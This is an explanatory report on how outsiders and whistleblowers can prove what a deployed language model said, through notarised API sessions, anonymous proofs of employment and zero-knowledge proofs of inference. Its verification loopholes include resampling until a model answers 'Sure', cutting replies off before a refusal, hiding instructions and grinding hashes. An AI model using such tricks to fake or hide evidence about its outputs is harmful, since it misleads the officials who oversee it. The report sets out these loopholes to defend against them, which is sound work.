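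Anyone who relies on the notary's statement has to trust that the notary did not help the user invent the session. An official who can be online during the session can avoid relying on someone else by acting as the notary. Otherwise, the user can repeat the session with several independent notaries, so a forger would have to corrupt most of them.

In TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), notarising a 2-kilobyte response took between 3.6 and 15.5 seconds on typical connections. A faster mode took one to two seconds, but it has the notary connect to the server and relay the traffic, so anyone who can redirect that connection to a fake server can fool the notary. The developers recommend the slower mode when the stakes are high and the user may be dishonest, as in most accusations against a company. They released a first beta version in November 2026. *TLSNotary*, a roadmap from the tool's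 developer, PSE, lists support for TLS 1.3, the newest version of the protocol, as paused.

Staff can edit many internal pages, so a notarised wiki page shows only that the server sent the text, which the engineer may have typed an hour earlier. The company would also have good grounds to object if an employee let an outsider take part in a connection to its internal systems.

### Notarising a deployed model's answers

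The method works better on a model that the company already offers to the public through an API, a web address to which customers' programs send requests. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) notarised API exchanges with models from several companies. A short request to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds directly and about 2.5 seconds with a notary. By the 32nd message of a conversation, the notarised request took 6.6 seconds, because each request repeats the conversation so far. The extra time depends on the length of the text and hardly at all on the size of the model, because the proof doesn't cover the model's calculations.

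With this method, the engineer or any customer could show, without access to the weights, that the company's server gave a dangerous answer to one of the 200 requests. The official should insist on seeing the whole request, because a hidden part may be an instruction to repeat text that the user wrote. The user may also have asked a thousand times and kept the worst answer. The method also does not prove which model the server ran. Grigor and colleagues assume that the API provider behaves correctly. This is reasonable when the answer embarrasses the provider, but it does not help to show that the deployed model is the one that scored 62.

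### Proving that someone works at the company

An anonymous report is more credible if the official knows that its author works at the company. To show this, an employee can use the same tools to prove that they hold an email sent from a staff address and signed by the company's server, while revealing only the domain.

Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in technology and government, worked on such proofs with Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab for four months in 2025. The lab's *How ASML and Psst collaborated to reclaim identity from platforms* (2026) describes the results as prototypes. One is a browser extension that uses TLSNotary to show that a person's LinkedIn account lists a verified work email address, without collecting the person's name. Another checks the DKIM signature on a message sent from a work address.

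The lab also built a system that holds reports until several people have raised the same concern. Each person encrypts a report and tags it with a company and an issue, such as "AI safety". The software splits the encrypted report into fragments and stores them on independent servers, which release them to the recipient only when enough reports with matching tags have arrived. Psst has run an online deposit box since January 2025, but according to its website, its lawyers match deposits by hand.

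Automatic matching needs a way to stop one person from filing three reports. A common solution is to derive a fixed code from the email that proves employment, so that a second report based on the same email shows the same code. Londhe and colleagues warn that the mail server that received the email can also calculate the code and so identify who filed the report.

### Leakers without keys

Cryptographers have worked on anonymous leaks since at least 2001, when Rivest, Shamir and Tauman proposed ring signatures. A ring signature proves that someone in a group signed a document without revealing who. Every member of the group must already have a public key, and a company's staff rarely do.

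In *Real World Secret Leaking*, Knopf (2019) designed the attested drop protocol for people who have only an email address. The leaker anonymously gives an outside organisation, the attestor, a list of possible leakers that includes their own address. The attestor sends a challenge message to everyone on the list. Only the leaker expects it, and uses it to complete a credential for signing documents. A reader who trusts the attestor learns that the signer could read mail sent to one of those addresses. The leaker can repeat the process with several attestors, and a sceptical reader needs to trust only one of them. However, the messages may alert the employer that somebody is planning a leak.

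Under Knopf's standard, the leaker is protected if nobody can identify them more reliably than by picking a name at random from the list. If the list contains only the eight people who saw the internal run, a random guess already has a one-in-eight chance of being right. The employer also knows who opened the log and who complained about the result, and cryptography can't remove that knowledge. With 3,000 employees on the list, the engineer would be much harder to find, but the official would learn only that the report came from one of them, and most of them know nothing about the test.

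### From a genuine record to a fact about the model

A company's mail server checks which account sent a message, not whether its contents are true, so it would sign an email containing "62 of 200" or "4 of 200". The manager who wrote to the contractor may have misread a chart or repeated a rumour.

An automatic message would be better evidence than a manager's remark. Suppose the company's test system emails a report after every run, with the score, the settings, and hashes of the full log and the weights. A signed copy, sent from an address that only the test system can use, would connect the log to the company, and an official could check the log against its hash. The official would still have to trust the test system to have recorded the run correctly, because neither the signature nor the hashes prove that those weights produced those answers.

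## How a language model's computation is turned into a provable statement

An official who receives a signed test report still has to trust the system that wrote it. A proof of inference replaces that trust with a calculation that the official can check without having the weights. Building such a proof takes five steps:

1. Write the model as additions and multiplications of whole numbers.
2. Commit to the weights.
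3. Prove the matrix products, which make up most of the model's arithmetic.
4. Prove the remaining operations by looking up their results in a public table.
5. Replace the official's live questions with a hash, so that the proof becomes a file.

### The model as arithmetic

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) tests a proof system on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 64 layers and lists of 5,120 numbers. Within a layer, the model mostly multiplies the lists by matrices of weights. Between these multiplications it applies a few non-linear steps, such as normalisation, which rescales a list to a standard size, and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and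 uses the scores to pick the next token.

When a model generates text, it runs through all its layers once for each new token. A prover can avoid these repeated passes because it already has the answer. Solberg's prover runs the question and answer through the model together in one pass, and proves that the model would have picked each token of the answer given the tokens before it.

Proof systems calculate in a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 for some prime *p*. Results of *p* or more wrap round, so with *p* = 101, 60 + 50 gives 9. An arithmetic circuit is a calculation written as layers of gates, where each gate adds or multiplies two numbers from the previous layer. Matrix products fit this form directly because they use only addition and multiplication.

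Fields are useful because two different polynomials of degree *d* in one variable agree at no more than *d* points. If *p* is in the billions and *d* is small, comparing two polynomials at one random point will almost always show whether they differ. Nearly every check in these proofs reduces to such a comparison.

### Checking a matrix product by hand

A method that the computer scientist Freivalds published in the 1970s shows how someone can check a matrix product without redoing it. Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that their product *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random vector, say *r* = (10, 3), and works modulo 101:

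- *B* times *r* is (5 × 10 + 6 × 3, 7 × 10 + 8 × 3) = (68, 94).
- *A* times that result is (68 + 2 × 94, 3 × 68 + 4 × 94) = (256, 580), which wraps to (54, 75).
- *C* times *r* is (19 × 10 + 22 × 3, 43 × 10 + 50 × 3) = (256, 580), which also wraps to (54, 75).

The results match, so the claim passes. If the prover changes the 50 to 51, the second entry in the last calculation becomes 583, which wraps to 78, instead of 580, and the verifier rejects the claim. The difference is the error, 1, times the second number in *r*. The false claim passes only if that number is 0, which has a probability of 1/*p*, here 1 in 101. With a prime near 2<sup>31</sup>, the probability is about 1 in 2 billion. Adding more errors doesn't help the prover, because the errors in a row cancel for at most one in *p* choices of *r*.

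For two matrices of 5,120 by 5,120 numbers, computing the product the ordinary way takes about 134 billion multiplications, while checking a claimed product with Freivalds' test takes about 79 million. Proof systems aim for a similar saving. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a proof that multiplying an *a* by *n* matrix by an *n* by *b* weight matrix gives a certain result. The number of equations to prove grows with *an* + *nb*, whereas computing the product takes *a* × *n* × *b* multiplications. In later proofs, the prover can reuse the part that concerns the weights.

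### Sumcheck: the same check without the weights

The official cannot run Freivalds' test on a secret model, because *B* would contain the weights. The sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, avoids this problem. It reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single value of each polynomial involved. The prover can then open those values from a commitment.

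To use it, the prover and verifier treat each matrix as a polynomial. The matrix *C* becomes

*C*(*x*, *y*) = 19(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) + 22(1 − *x*)*y* + 43*x*(1 − *y*) + 50*xy*.

Setting *x* and *y* to 0 or 1 gives back the four entries, but the formula also has a value at every other point. This polynomial is called the multilinear extension of the table. A larger table needs one variable for each binary digit of an entry's position, so 20 variables cover about a million entries. The claim that *C* is the product of *A* and *B* now reads

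*C*(*x*, *y*) = *A*(*x*, 0) × *B*(0, *y*) + *A*(*x*, 1) × *B*(1, *y*).

The prover has already committed to *A* and *B* with a polynomial commitment, which allows the prover to reveal the polynomial's value at any one point and prove that the value is right. The check then runs as follows:

1. The verifier picks a random point, say *x* = 2 and *y* = 3, and calculates from the claimed *C* that *C*(2, 3) = 100.
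2. The prover sends the polynomial *g*(*k*) = *A*(2, *k*) × *B*(*k*, 3), which is 40 + 18*k* + 2*k*<sup>2</sup>. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
3. The verifier picks a random *k*, say 7, and calculates *g*(7) = 264, which wraps to 62.
4. The prover opens the commitments and reveals that *A*(2, 7) = 12 and *B*(7, 3) = 22. Their product is also 264, so the claim passes.

The verifier has learned one value of the weight polynomial but none of the four weights. If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50, *C*(2, 3) would have been 106. The prover would have had to send a false *g* to match that value, and a false *g* of the same degree agrees with the true one at at most two values of *k*.

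A sum with more terms takes more rounds. Suppose the prover claims that

*H* = Σ *h*(*b*<sub>1</sub>, …, *b*<sub>*m*</sub>),

where the sum runs over all 2<sup>*m*</sup> ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. In the first round, the prover leaves the first variable open, adds up over all the others, and sends the resulting polynomial *q*<sub>1</sub>. The verifier checks that *q*<sub>1</sub>(0) + *q*<sub>1</sub>(1) = *H* and picks a random *r*<sub>1</sub>. The new claim is that the remaining sum, with the first variable fixed at *r*<sub>1</sub>, equals *q*<sub>1</sub>(*r*<sub>1</sub>). Each round removes one variable and halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. At the end the verifier needs only the value of *h* at one random point. If *h* has degree at most *d* in each variable, a false claim survives with a probability of at most *md*/*p*.

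### Working back from the answer to the weights

A model has many layers, and the official knows only the first layer's input and the last layer's output. The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, starts from a claim about the output and converts it, one layer at a time, into a claim about the input.

Number the layers of the circuit from 0 at the output to *d* at the input, and let *V*<sub>*i*</sub>(*z*) be the value of gate *z* in layer *i*. Let add<sub>*i*</sub>(*z*, *b*, *c*) be 1 if that gate adds values *b* and *c* from the layer below, and 0 otherwise, and let mult<sub>*i*</sub> do the same for multiplication. Then

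*V*<sub>*i*</sub>(*z*) = Σ<sub>*b*,*c*</sub> { add<sub>*i*</sub>(*z*, *b*, *c*) × (*V*<sub>*i*+1</sub>(*b*) + *V*<sub>*i*+1</sub>(*c*)) + mult<sub>*i*</sub>(*z*, *b*, *c*) × *V*<sub>*i*+1</sub>(*b*) × *V*<sub>*i*+1</sub>(*c*) }.

The sum has many terms, but for any one gate, only the term that describes what the gate does can be non-zero. Writing the equation as a sum makes it possible to use sumcheck. The verifier picks a random *z*, and sumcheck turns the claim about layer *i* into claims about the layer below at two random points. The prover and verifier merge these into a claim at one point and repeat the process for the next layer down. The last claim concerns the input, which consists of the public question and the secret weights. The verifier evaluates the question's part directly, and the prover opens the weights' part from the commitment. Sanjaya and colleagues use a longer version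 of the equation, with extra terms for gates that read weights straight from the input layer.

The plain protocol does unnecessary work on matrix products because the circuit has a gate for every multiplication. According to *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026), proving a product this way can take many times longer than computing it, while a protocol designed for matrix products adds a fraction of a percent to the computing time. Practical systems therefore check matrix products with a method like the one in the worked example, and keep GKR's method of going back through the layers.

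### Looking up the non-linear steps

Softmax needs exponentials and normalisation needs square roots, and neither can be written as a short series of additions and multiplications. Division is also a problem, because the algebraically correct answer in a finite field may not be the ordinary quotient. Modulo 101, 7 divided by 2 is 54 rather than 3.5, because 2 × 54 = 108, which wraps to 7.

Provers solve this with a lookup table, a public list of inputs with their correct outputs. Instead of calculating an exponential inside the proof, the prover states the result and proves that the pair of input and result is somewhere in the table. One popular method, called LogUp, proves this for all lookups at once. If the prover looks up the values *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and uses table entry *v* a total of *m*(*v*) times, then

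Σ<sub>*i*</sub> 1/(*Z* − *a*<sub>*i*</sub>) = Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *m*(*v*)/(*Z* − *v*).

Suppose the table holds the numbers 1 to 5 and the prover looks up 2, 2 and 5. Both sides equal 2/(*Z* − 2) + 1/(*Z* − 5). If the prover had looked up a 7, the left side would contain 1/(*Z* − 7), and no counts on the right could produce that term. The verifier compares the two sides at a random *Z*. To look up a pair of numbers, the prover first uses another random number to combine them into one.

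Tables also let the prover prove rounding, which a model that uses whole numbers does constantly. Suppose the model divides 1,003 by 16 and rounds to 63. The prover states the 63 and uses a lookup in a table of the numbers from 0 to 15 to prove that 1,003 + 8 − 16 × 63 is in that range. The result is 3, so the check passes. An answer of 62 would give 19, and 64 would give −13, which wraps round to just below *p*, so both would fail the lookup.

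Matrix products take up most of the arithmetic when a model runs on an ordinary graphics processor, but proving them adds relatively little work. The extra work grows with the size of the matrices, not with the number of multiplications. Softmax and normalisation take up more of the work in a proof, because the prover has to commit to and look up individual values. In Solberg's system, softmax needs a separate committed value and lookup for every pair of tokens that the model compares. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B makes about 21 billion such comparisons, across 64 layers with 40 sets of scores each. The number grows with the square of the text's length.

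### From a conversation to a file

So far the verifier has had to be present to pick random numbers, which would be awkward for an engineer who wants to send a proof anonymously. The prover also has to state *C* before learning those numbers. A prover who knew in advance that the verifier would pick *r* = (10, 3) could have claimed that the bottom row of *C* was (46, 40). That row is wrong, but it would have passed because 46 × 10 + 40 × 3 is also 580.

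The Fiat–Shamir method, from 1986, removes the need for a live verifier. Whenever the protocol requires a random number, the prover hashes the statement and everything sent so far, and uses the result. The prover can't know this number before fixing the messages that go into the hash. Anyone who receives the finished proof can later recompute the hashes and run the same checks without contacting the prover.

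A prover working alone can make unlimited private attempts to cheat, whereas a live verifier would notice someone who failed a hundred times. A prover with the false 51 can keep changing some unimportant random value and hashing again until the second number in *r* comes out as 0. In the toy field, that takes about 101 attempts. Even with a prime near 2<sup>31</sup>, it takes about 2 billion, and a graphics processor can compute that many hashes in seconds.

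Real systems therefore pick their random numbers from a much larger field. Solberg uses a 31-bit prime for the model's own numbers, but each random number consists of four or eight field elements, which gives at least 2<sup>124</sup> possibilities. A cheater's chance of success is about 2<sup>−103</sup> for each hash computed. Someone who computed 2<sup>80</sup> hashes would have less than one chance in eight million. These figures assume that the hash behaves like a random function and covers everything it should. Attackers can exploit a badly designed system where either assumption fails.

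### The proof concerns an integer version of the model

Companies usually run their models with floating-point numbers, which store a limited number of digits and a scale. Every sum is rounded, so the order of addition can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of work by the company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

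The order of addition can change between runs because servers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the processor splits up its sums. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Willison, the constantly varying batch size is the main reason nearly all hosted models are non-deterministic. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have almost the same score, and everything after that token may then change too.

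A proof needs a calculation with exactly one correct result. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) shows that imitating floating-point arithmetic inside a proof can make proving more than 1,200 times slower. Most systems instead prove a quantised copy of the model. In a simple form of quantisation, if the largest weight in a matrix is 0.635, the developer can divide every weight by 0.005 and round, which gives whole numbers from −127 to 127. A weight of 0.1234 becomes 25, which stands for 0.125.

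The integer version only approximates the original model. When Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the original on Wikipedia text, the two ranked the same token first at 86.3% of positions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the integer version scored 81.8% and the original 83.2%. Yoon and colleagues tested nine models and found that precision matters more for the numbers passed between layers than for the weights. In several large models, the table used for normalisation caused much of the loss in quality, and a finer table for that step alone restored almost all of the lost quality.

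So a proof cannot directly confirm the internal run. The 62 harmful answers presumably came from the floating-point model, and the integer copy would word most of them differently. The engineer would have to run the 200 requests again on the copy and prove the new answers. If the copy gave 58 or 66 harmful answers, the company could hardly call the difference important. If it gave 30, the company could blame the conversion, and exam scores couldn't show whether it was right, because they don't measure how often a model refuses.

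A company could avoid the dispute by serving the integer version to its customers, and Solberg wrote software that does this. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead leaves the floating-point model unchanged. The server records intermediate numbers while it answers, and the prover later proves that a random sample of steps is correct to within the hardware's possible rounding error. Each check starts from the recorded inputs of that step, so small errors do not build up over the layers. The guarantee is looser, because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation requires proving 2,073 samples instead of 315.

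### Sums that wrap round

Working in a finite field can also let a wrong result pass the check. In the worked example, the prover could claim that the top left entry of *C* is 120 instead of 19. The two differ by 101, so they are the same number in that field, and the check can't distinguish them whichever random vector is used.

The remedy is to show that the true numbers are always too small to wrap around. A matrix product in a large model can add up 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers. Each product is at most 127 × 127 = 16,129, so the sum is at most about 528 million, well below Solberg's prime of about 2.13 billion. With 16-bit numbers, the sum of just two products could exceed the prime. Primes of about 255 bits avoid this problem, but processors handle numbers that large slowly, so designers use small primes and take the extra care they require.

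Numbers can also wrap outside the matrix products. One step in normalisation multiplies a sum by a power of two. If the sum is 130,050 and the multiplier is 2<sup>14</sup>, the product exceeds Solberg's prime by 32,767, so without a further check a cheat could pass off 32,767 as the result. While developing the system, Solberg found numbers that a cheat could have used to exploit a similar gap in another step, and closed it by adding checks on the size of the inputs.

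Lookups have a similar problem. A value *a* that is not in the table adds 1/(*Z* − *a*) to the left side of the LogUp equation, but *p* copies add *p*/(*Z* − *a*), which is 0 modulo *p*, so the equation would not detect them. For a text of 16,384 tokens, Solberg's proof for Qwen2.5-32B makes about 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times *p*, so the prover splits them into groups each smaller than *p*.

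An official cannot tell from a passing proof whether its designer dealt with every such case. Someone has to check the equations one by one, or have a computer check a formal proof of them.

### Chance, hidden instructions and cut-off answers

Models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability. If a model begins its reply to a hazardous request with "No" 97% of the time and with "Sure" 3% of the time, a prover who controls the randomness can repeat the request until "Sure" comes up, which takes about 33 attempts on average. The resulting proof would be valid but quite misleading about how the model normally behaves.

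To prevent this, the random choices must follow from a seed that the prover did not choose. In Solberg's system, the verifier supplies a random number. The prover hashes it with the weight commitment, the question and the sampling settings, and the resulting seed determines every random choice in the answer. An official could give the engineer such a number for the test. The engineer could still withhold answers that turned out harmless, so the official should expect a proof for each of the 200 requests. Provers can also avoid randomness by always taking the most likely token, but then the answers may differ from what customers see.

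The statement must also cover the whole text. As with a notarised conversation, the official needs to see every token that went into the model, including any hidden instructions. The proof must also show that the answer is complete. Otherwise, the beginning of any real answer would pass as the whole answer, and an accuser could cut off a reply just before the model refused. Solberg's statement includes the rule that determines when the model stops.

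### Why the commitment is not the hash of the weights file

If the engineer's test log contains the SHA-256 hash of the weights file, that hash will not match the commitment in the proof, even if both come from the same model. This is partly because the proof concerns the quantised weights. Solberg's conversion program also applies a fixed rotation to the numbers within the model, which makes them easier to round, and merges some of the weights into others.

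The two strings would differ even if the file already held the right integers, because a hash lets someone check the whole file, while the sumcheck protocol needs the value of the weight polynomial at a random point. To make this possible, Solberg's prover encodes the weights in a longer, redundant form, puts the encoded numbers in Merkle trees, and hashes the tops of those trees to get the commitment. Song commits to the weights exactly as the company runs them, without converting them to integers, but also has to encode them first.

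Anyone can link the two strings for a model with public weights by hashing the file, running the published conversion program on it and comparing both results with the strings. For Qwen2.5-32B, the conversion takes less than four minutes on one graphics processor. The program uses floating-point numbers, so other hardware may occasionally round a weight differently, and a mismatch is again only weak evidence.

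If the weights are secret, there are three ways to make the link:

- *An inspection*: an official with the power to do so has the company hash the file and run the conversion under supervision. The weights can stay in the building.
- *A record*: the company or an independent body publishes both strings when the model is released. The official then has to trust whoever computed them.
- *A second proof*: the prover shows in zero knowledge that one secret file gives both the hash and the commitment.

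The second proof would be slow to produce. Solberg built a circuit for the hash function BLAKE3, which takes about 1.3 to 2.8 microseconds to prove per 64 bytes. At that speed, hashing the 65 gigabytes of Qwen2.5-32B's original weights inside a proof would take roughly 20 to 50 minutes, and hashing a trillion weights would take 11 to 24 hours. These times exclude the conversion, which is harder to prove because it uses floating-point numbers. If the log uses SHA-256, the prover would also need a circuit for that hash.

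A company that commits to its own secret weights could also cheat by including numbers outside the permitted range, so that sums wrap around in ways the designer had ruled out. Solberg estimates that one proof per model, with one lookup per weight, would prevent this, but has not built it.

### What the proof gives away

A proof that can be checked without the weights may still reveal information about them. The messages in the sumcheck protocol depend on the secret numbers, and each message reveals a little about them. Solberg's system does nothing to prevent this. Every proof reveals some of the encoded weights at random positions, and after about 19,000 proofs a recipient could calculate all the weights. The system is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

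To get zero knowledge, the prover has to add masking. Sanjaya and colleagues blend enough random values into the committed polynomials to cover every point the prover will open. Benno and colleagues put the prover's messages inside commitments and combine the whole calculation with a random one before anyone checks it. An engineer would have to confirm that the software includes such a step.

Even a fully masked proof reveals some things about the model. Most systems treat the architecture as public, because the verifier must know which numbers each layer adds and multiplies. The recipient learns the number of layers, their sizes and often the constants used for rounding. Song tries to hide the architecture too, but the current design still reveals the rough dimensions of some models.

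Failed proofs can also leak information. If a company serves a floating-point model but proves the computation of an integer copy, the two will sometimes disagree, and the company can't prove the answer it served. Whether they disagree depends on secret numbers inside the model. Song shows that if the two ever disagree, someone who asks enough questions can learn something about those numbers from the pattern of missing proofs.

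In the basic setup, the question and answer are also public, so a proof that the model explained how to make a weapon would have to come with the explanation. Developers often keep their architectures secret, so an engineer who published a proof could be accused of disclosing a trade secret even if the weights never left the company.

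## What current systems can prove about large models, and at what cost

By the end of 2026, one graphics processor could prove that an open model with 32 billion weights produced a 4,096-token text, in about a minute and a half and for roughly six cents. Another system could prove what a model with 400 billion weights would write next while keeping the weights secret. Proving still takes about 40 to 95 times as much computing as running the model. For the engineer, the price matters less than how much of an answer each proof covers and what information it reveals.

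### From single passes to whole answers

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds (about 13 minutes) to prove one pass of the 13-billion-weight model LLaMa-2-13B over 2,048 tokens. The proof hid the weights and was smaller than 200 kilobytes. But proving a whole generated answer this way means repeating the proof over the growing text for each new token.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why proving is slow. AI processors are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use field elements of 31 to 256 bits. The prover must also commit to every intermediate number in the calculation and move them all in and out of memory. In one system that proves further training of a model with 7 billion weights, a single training step takes up 2.9 terabytes in total. It fits on an 80-gigabyte processor only because the prover handles one layer at a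 time.

Memory was also the main problem for zkGPT, a 2025 system for GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. Its developers reported 21.8 seconds per proof on a 16-core machine, for a text that Xia and colleagues infer was 32 tokens long. When Sanjaya and colleagues ran zkGPT on a 192-core machine, a proof for 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long as the model took to process the tokens. Using more than 16 threads barely helped, because the extra threads were waiting for data. Going from 64 to 256 tokens raised memory use from 240 to 532 gigabytes.

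zkComposer splits the calculation into parts, each covering some of the layers or a stretch of the text. Neighbouring parts share a commitment to the numbers that pass between them, so a dishonest prover cannot change those numbers. Several machines or cores can prove different parts at once, which made proving up to 6.84 times faster than with zkGPT. A prover with little memory can instead prove the parts one after another, which cut peak memory use by a factor of up to 8.1.

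Newer systems prove a complete generated text at once. DeepProve proves 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, and its proofs take 1 to 3.7 seconds to check. Xia and colleagues collected these speeds, measured on ordinary server processors, from the developers. Models of this size are useful for testing a proof system, but they are hundreds of times smaller than commercial models.

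### FlashProve: a 400-billion-weight model with the weights hidden

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and released it in November 2026. They tested it on Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of the many alternative blocks of weights in its layers. The prover's work grows with the number of weights one token uses, about 16 billion, instead of the full 400 billion.

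Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs as a way for users to check that a reply came from the model the developer named. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists other uses, such as detecting tampering with a company's servers and letting regulators check that a company serves only approved models. In all of these uses, the party that runs the model also makes the proof, and none is intended for an employee who wants to prove something against the company's wishes.

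On one H100, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. The computer running the prover also needs about 290 gigabytes of main memory, from which the prover loads the weights in layer-sized pieces. The prover spends 39 minutes committing to the weights before the first proof.

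That speed depends on proving many requests together. Razzaq reports that a batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, or 9 seconds per request, while a request on its own takes nearly a minute. Much of the work concerns the weights, and the requests in a batch share it. Xia and colleagues measured a similar fixed overhead in a prover for further training, where opening the weight commitment took nearly the same time for 64 tokens as for 2,048. Batching could help an engineer with 200 answers to prove, but not someone with a single alarming answer.

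#### What one proof covers

By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token. The official gets a text of up to 1,024 tokens and a proof of which next token the committed model ranks first. This is enough to show that a request went to the right model, since a substitute would soon rank a different token first. It is much less useful for showing that a model explained how to make a weapon, because an 800-token explanation would need 800 proofs.

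FlashProve also has an optional policy that checks every token of a stored reply in one proof. Solberg, who compares FlashProve with his own system, Sable, points out that this policy is looser than requiring each token to be the model's first choice. That stricter rule would reject a genuine answer from the original log at the first token where the integer copy disagrees. FlashProve's policy might accept the answer, so the engineer might not need to generate new ones.

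A looser rule also accepts answers that the model would not normally give. If it allowed two choices at 20 points in a reply, about a million replies would pass, and a dishonest accuser could search them for the most harmful one. An official would need to know exactly how far a token may fall behind the model's first choice. It would also help to run the same check on a few known harmless answers and see how easily someone could steer them.

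Two more gaps matter for evidence. FlashProve does not check random sampling, so it cannot show that an answer came from the random choices the official specified. And if someone cuts a reply short, for instance just before a refusal, the part that is left still passes as a shorter reply. The official could prevent this by asking for a second proof that, under the default policy, the model's next token after the answer is the end marker.

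#### What the computer has checked

FlashProve uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. It also provides a verifier written in Lean, which accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. This verifier is slow, so there is a faster one in C++ for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, and an official with an important case could run both.

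The theorem may not hold for the running code. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the code all describe the same system. Someone still has to read the Lean statements and decide whether they express the intended claim.

Nobody has formally checked FlashProve's prover. A bug there cannot make a correct verifier accept a false claim, so it poses little risk to the official. But the prover also generates the random values that hide the weights. If it reused one by mistake, its proofs might pass every check and still leak secrets. An employee who promised to reveal nothing would therefore be relying on the least-checked part of the system. Anthropic calls FlashProve a research prototype.

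### Sable: whole answers from open models

Sable covers more of each answer. One proof shows that the integer version of a model would produce exactly this reply, including the random choices and the point at which it stops. Random sampling adds almost nothing to the cost. On one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation graphics processor with 96 gigabytes of memory, Solberg measured these times for Qwen2.5-32B:

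| Text | Time to prove | Size of the proof | Time to check on one processor core |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 seconds |
| Four texts of 4,096 tokens | 253 seconds | 239 MiB | 26.8 seconds |
| One text of 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 seconds |

The last two rows cover the same number of tokens, but the single long text takes 57% longer because the model compares more pairs of tokens. Memory sets the upper limit on input size. In trials with a few layers, the processor ran out of memory on one text of 32,000 tokens and on eight texts of 4,096.

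Much of Sable's speed came from ordinary engineering. Solberg found that the graphics processor often sat idle while the main processor prepared its next task. Moving those tasks onto the graphics processor and replaying a recorded sequence of steps for identical layers cut the time for a 4,096-token proof from 134 seconds to 101, and smaller changes cut it to 92.5. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token, though it runs on a faster processor and doesn't hide the weights.

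Sable cannot produce proofs for some answers. On certain inputs, a number inside the model leaves the range that the integer version allows, and the prover stops. If the model is open, the official can confirm this by running the integer version. The official could not check this with secret weights, so an accuser could leave out inconvenient answers by falsely claiming that the prover had stopped.

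The official also needs a trustworthy copy of Sable's lookup tables and other constants. A prover who supplied the tables could alter the non-linear steps, and so prove an answer from a different function that still uses the right weights. For an open model, anyone can rebuild the tables with the published conversion program.

In August 2026, the start-up Attestable announced a system that would handle longer texts, as Sable does, while also hiding the weights. Xia and colleagues list its speed as 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the system is limited to a window of 16,000 tokens and to integer matrix products, and that the company labels the benchmarks alpha results. The speed is believable, since Sable proves 41 to 65 tokens per second for a model of nearly the same size. An official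 would still want to see the system's code and security proofs before relying on it. Both are available for FlashProve.

### FlashProve-Next: tested parts of a larger design

Despite its name, FlashProve-Next comes from Song, an independent researcher, not from Anthropic. Song designed it to prove answers from a floating-point model as a company serves it. His main objection to FlashProve is that it proves answers from a stand-in for the served model, so an honest company cannot always prove the answer it gave.

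The design covers hidden instructions, hidden reasoning, random sampling and tool calls, and is meant to keep the weights and most of the architecture secret. To keep track of what exists, Song labels each claim in his paper as a definition, a proof, an assumption, a measurement, an estimate or an open question.

The measurements cover much less than the design. The main complete run used Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights. Proving 153 random samples of its computation took 450.2 seconds and produced an 8 MiB proof. In this mode, the random choice of samples comes from outside the prover, and a provider whose bad computation exceeds the permitted limit has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of passing. The system also rejected all 14 kinds of cheating in Song's tests.

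For larger models, Song has run only parts of the system. He tested a 36-layer model with 4 billion weights in a reduced development setting. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, he connected the system to live serving software and proved one component in 1.49 seconds, with the relevant weights public. The paper leaves open whether the faster version of the prover is fully zero-knowledge, so an employee could not yet rely on it to protect secret weights.

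A proof about a floating-point model has to tolerate rounding errors, and if the tolerance is too small, the verifier will reject honest work. In Song's most encouraging result, checks on about 3.8 million pieces of honest computation across five models produced no false rejections. This supports his claim that proofs can work with unmodified serving software, although he has yet to show it with complete proofs for a large model.

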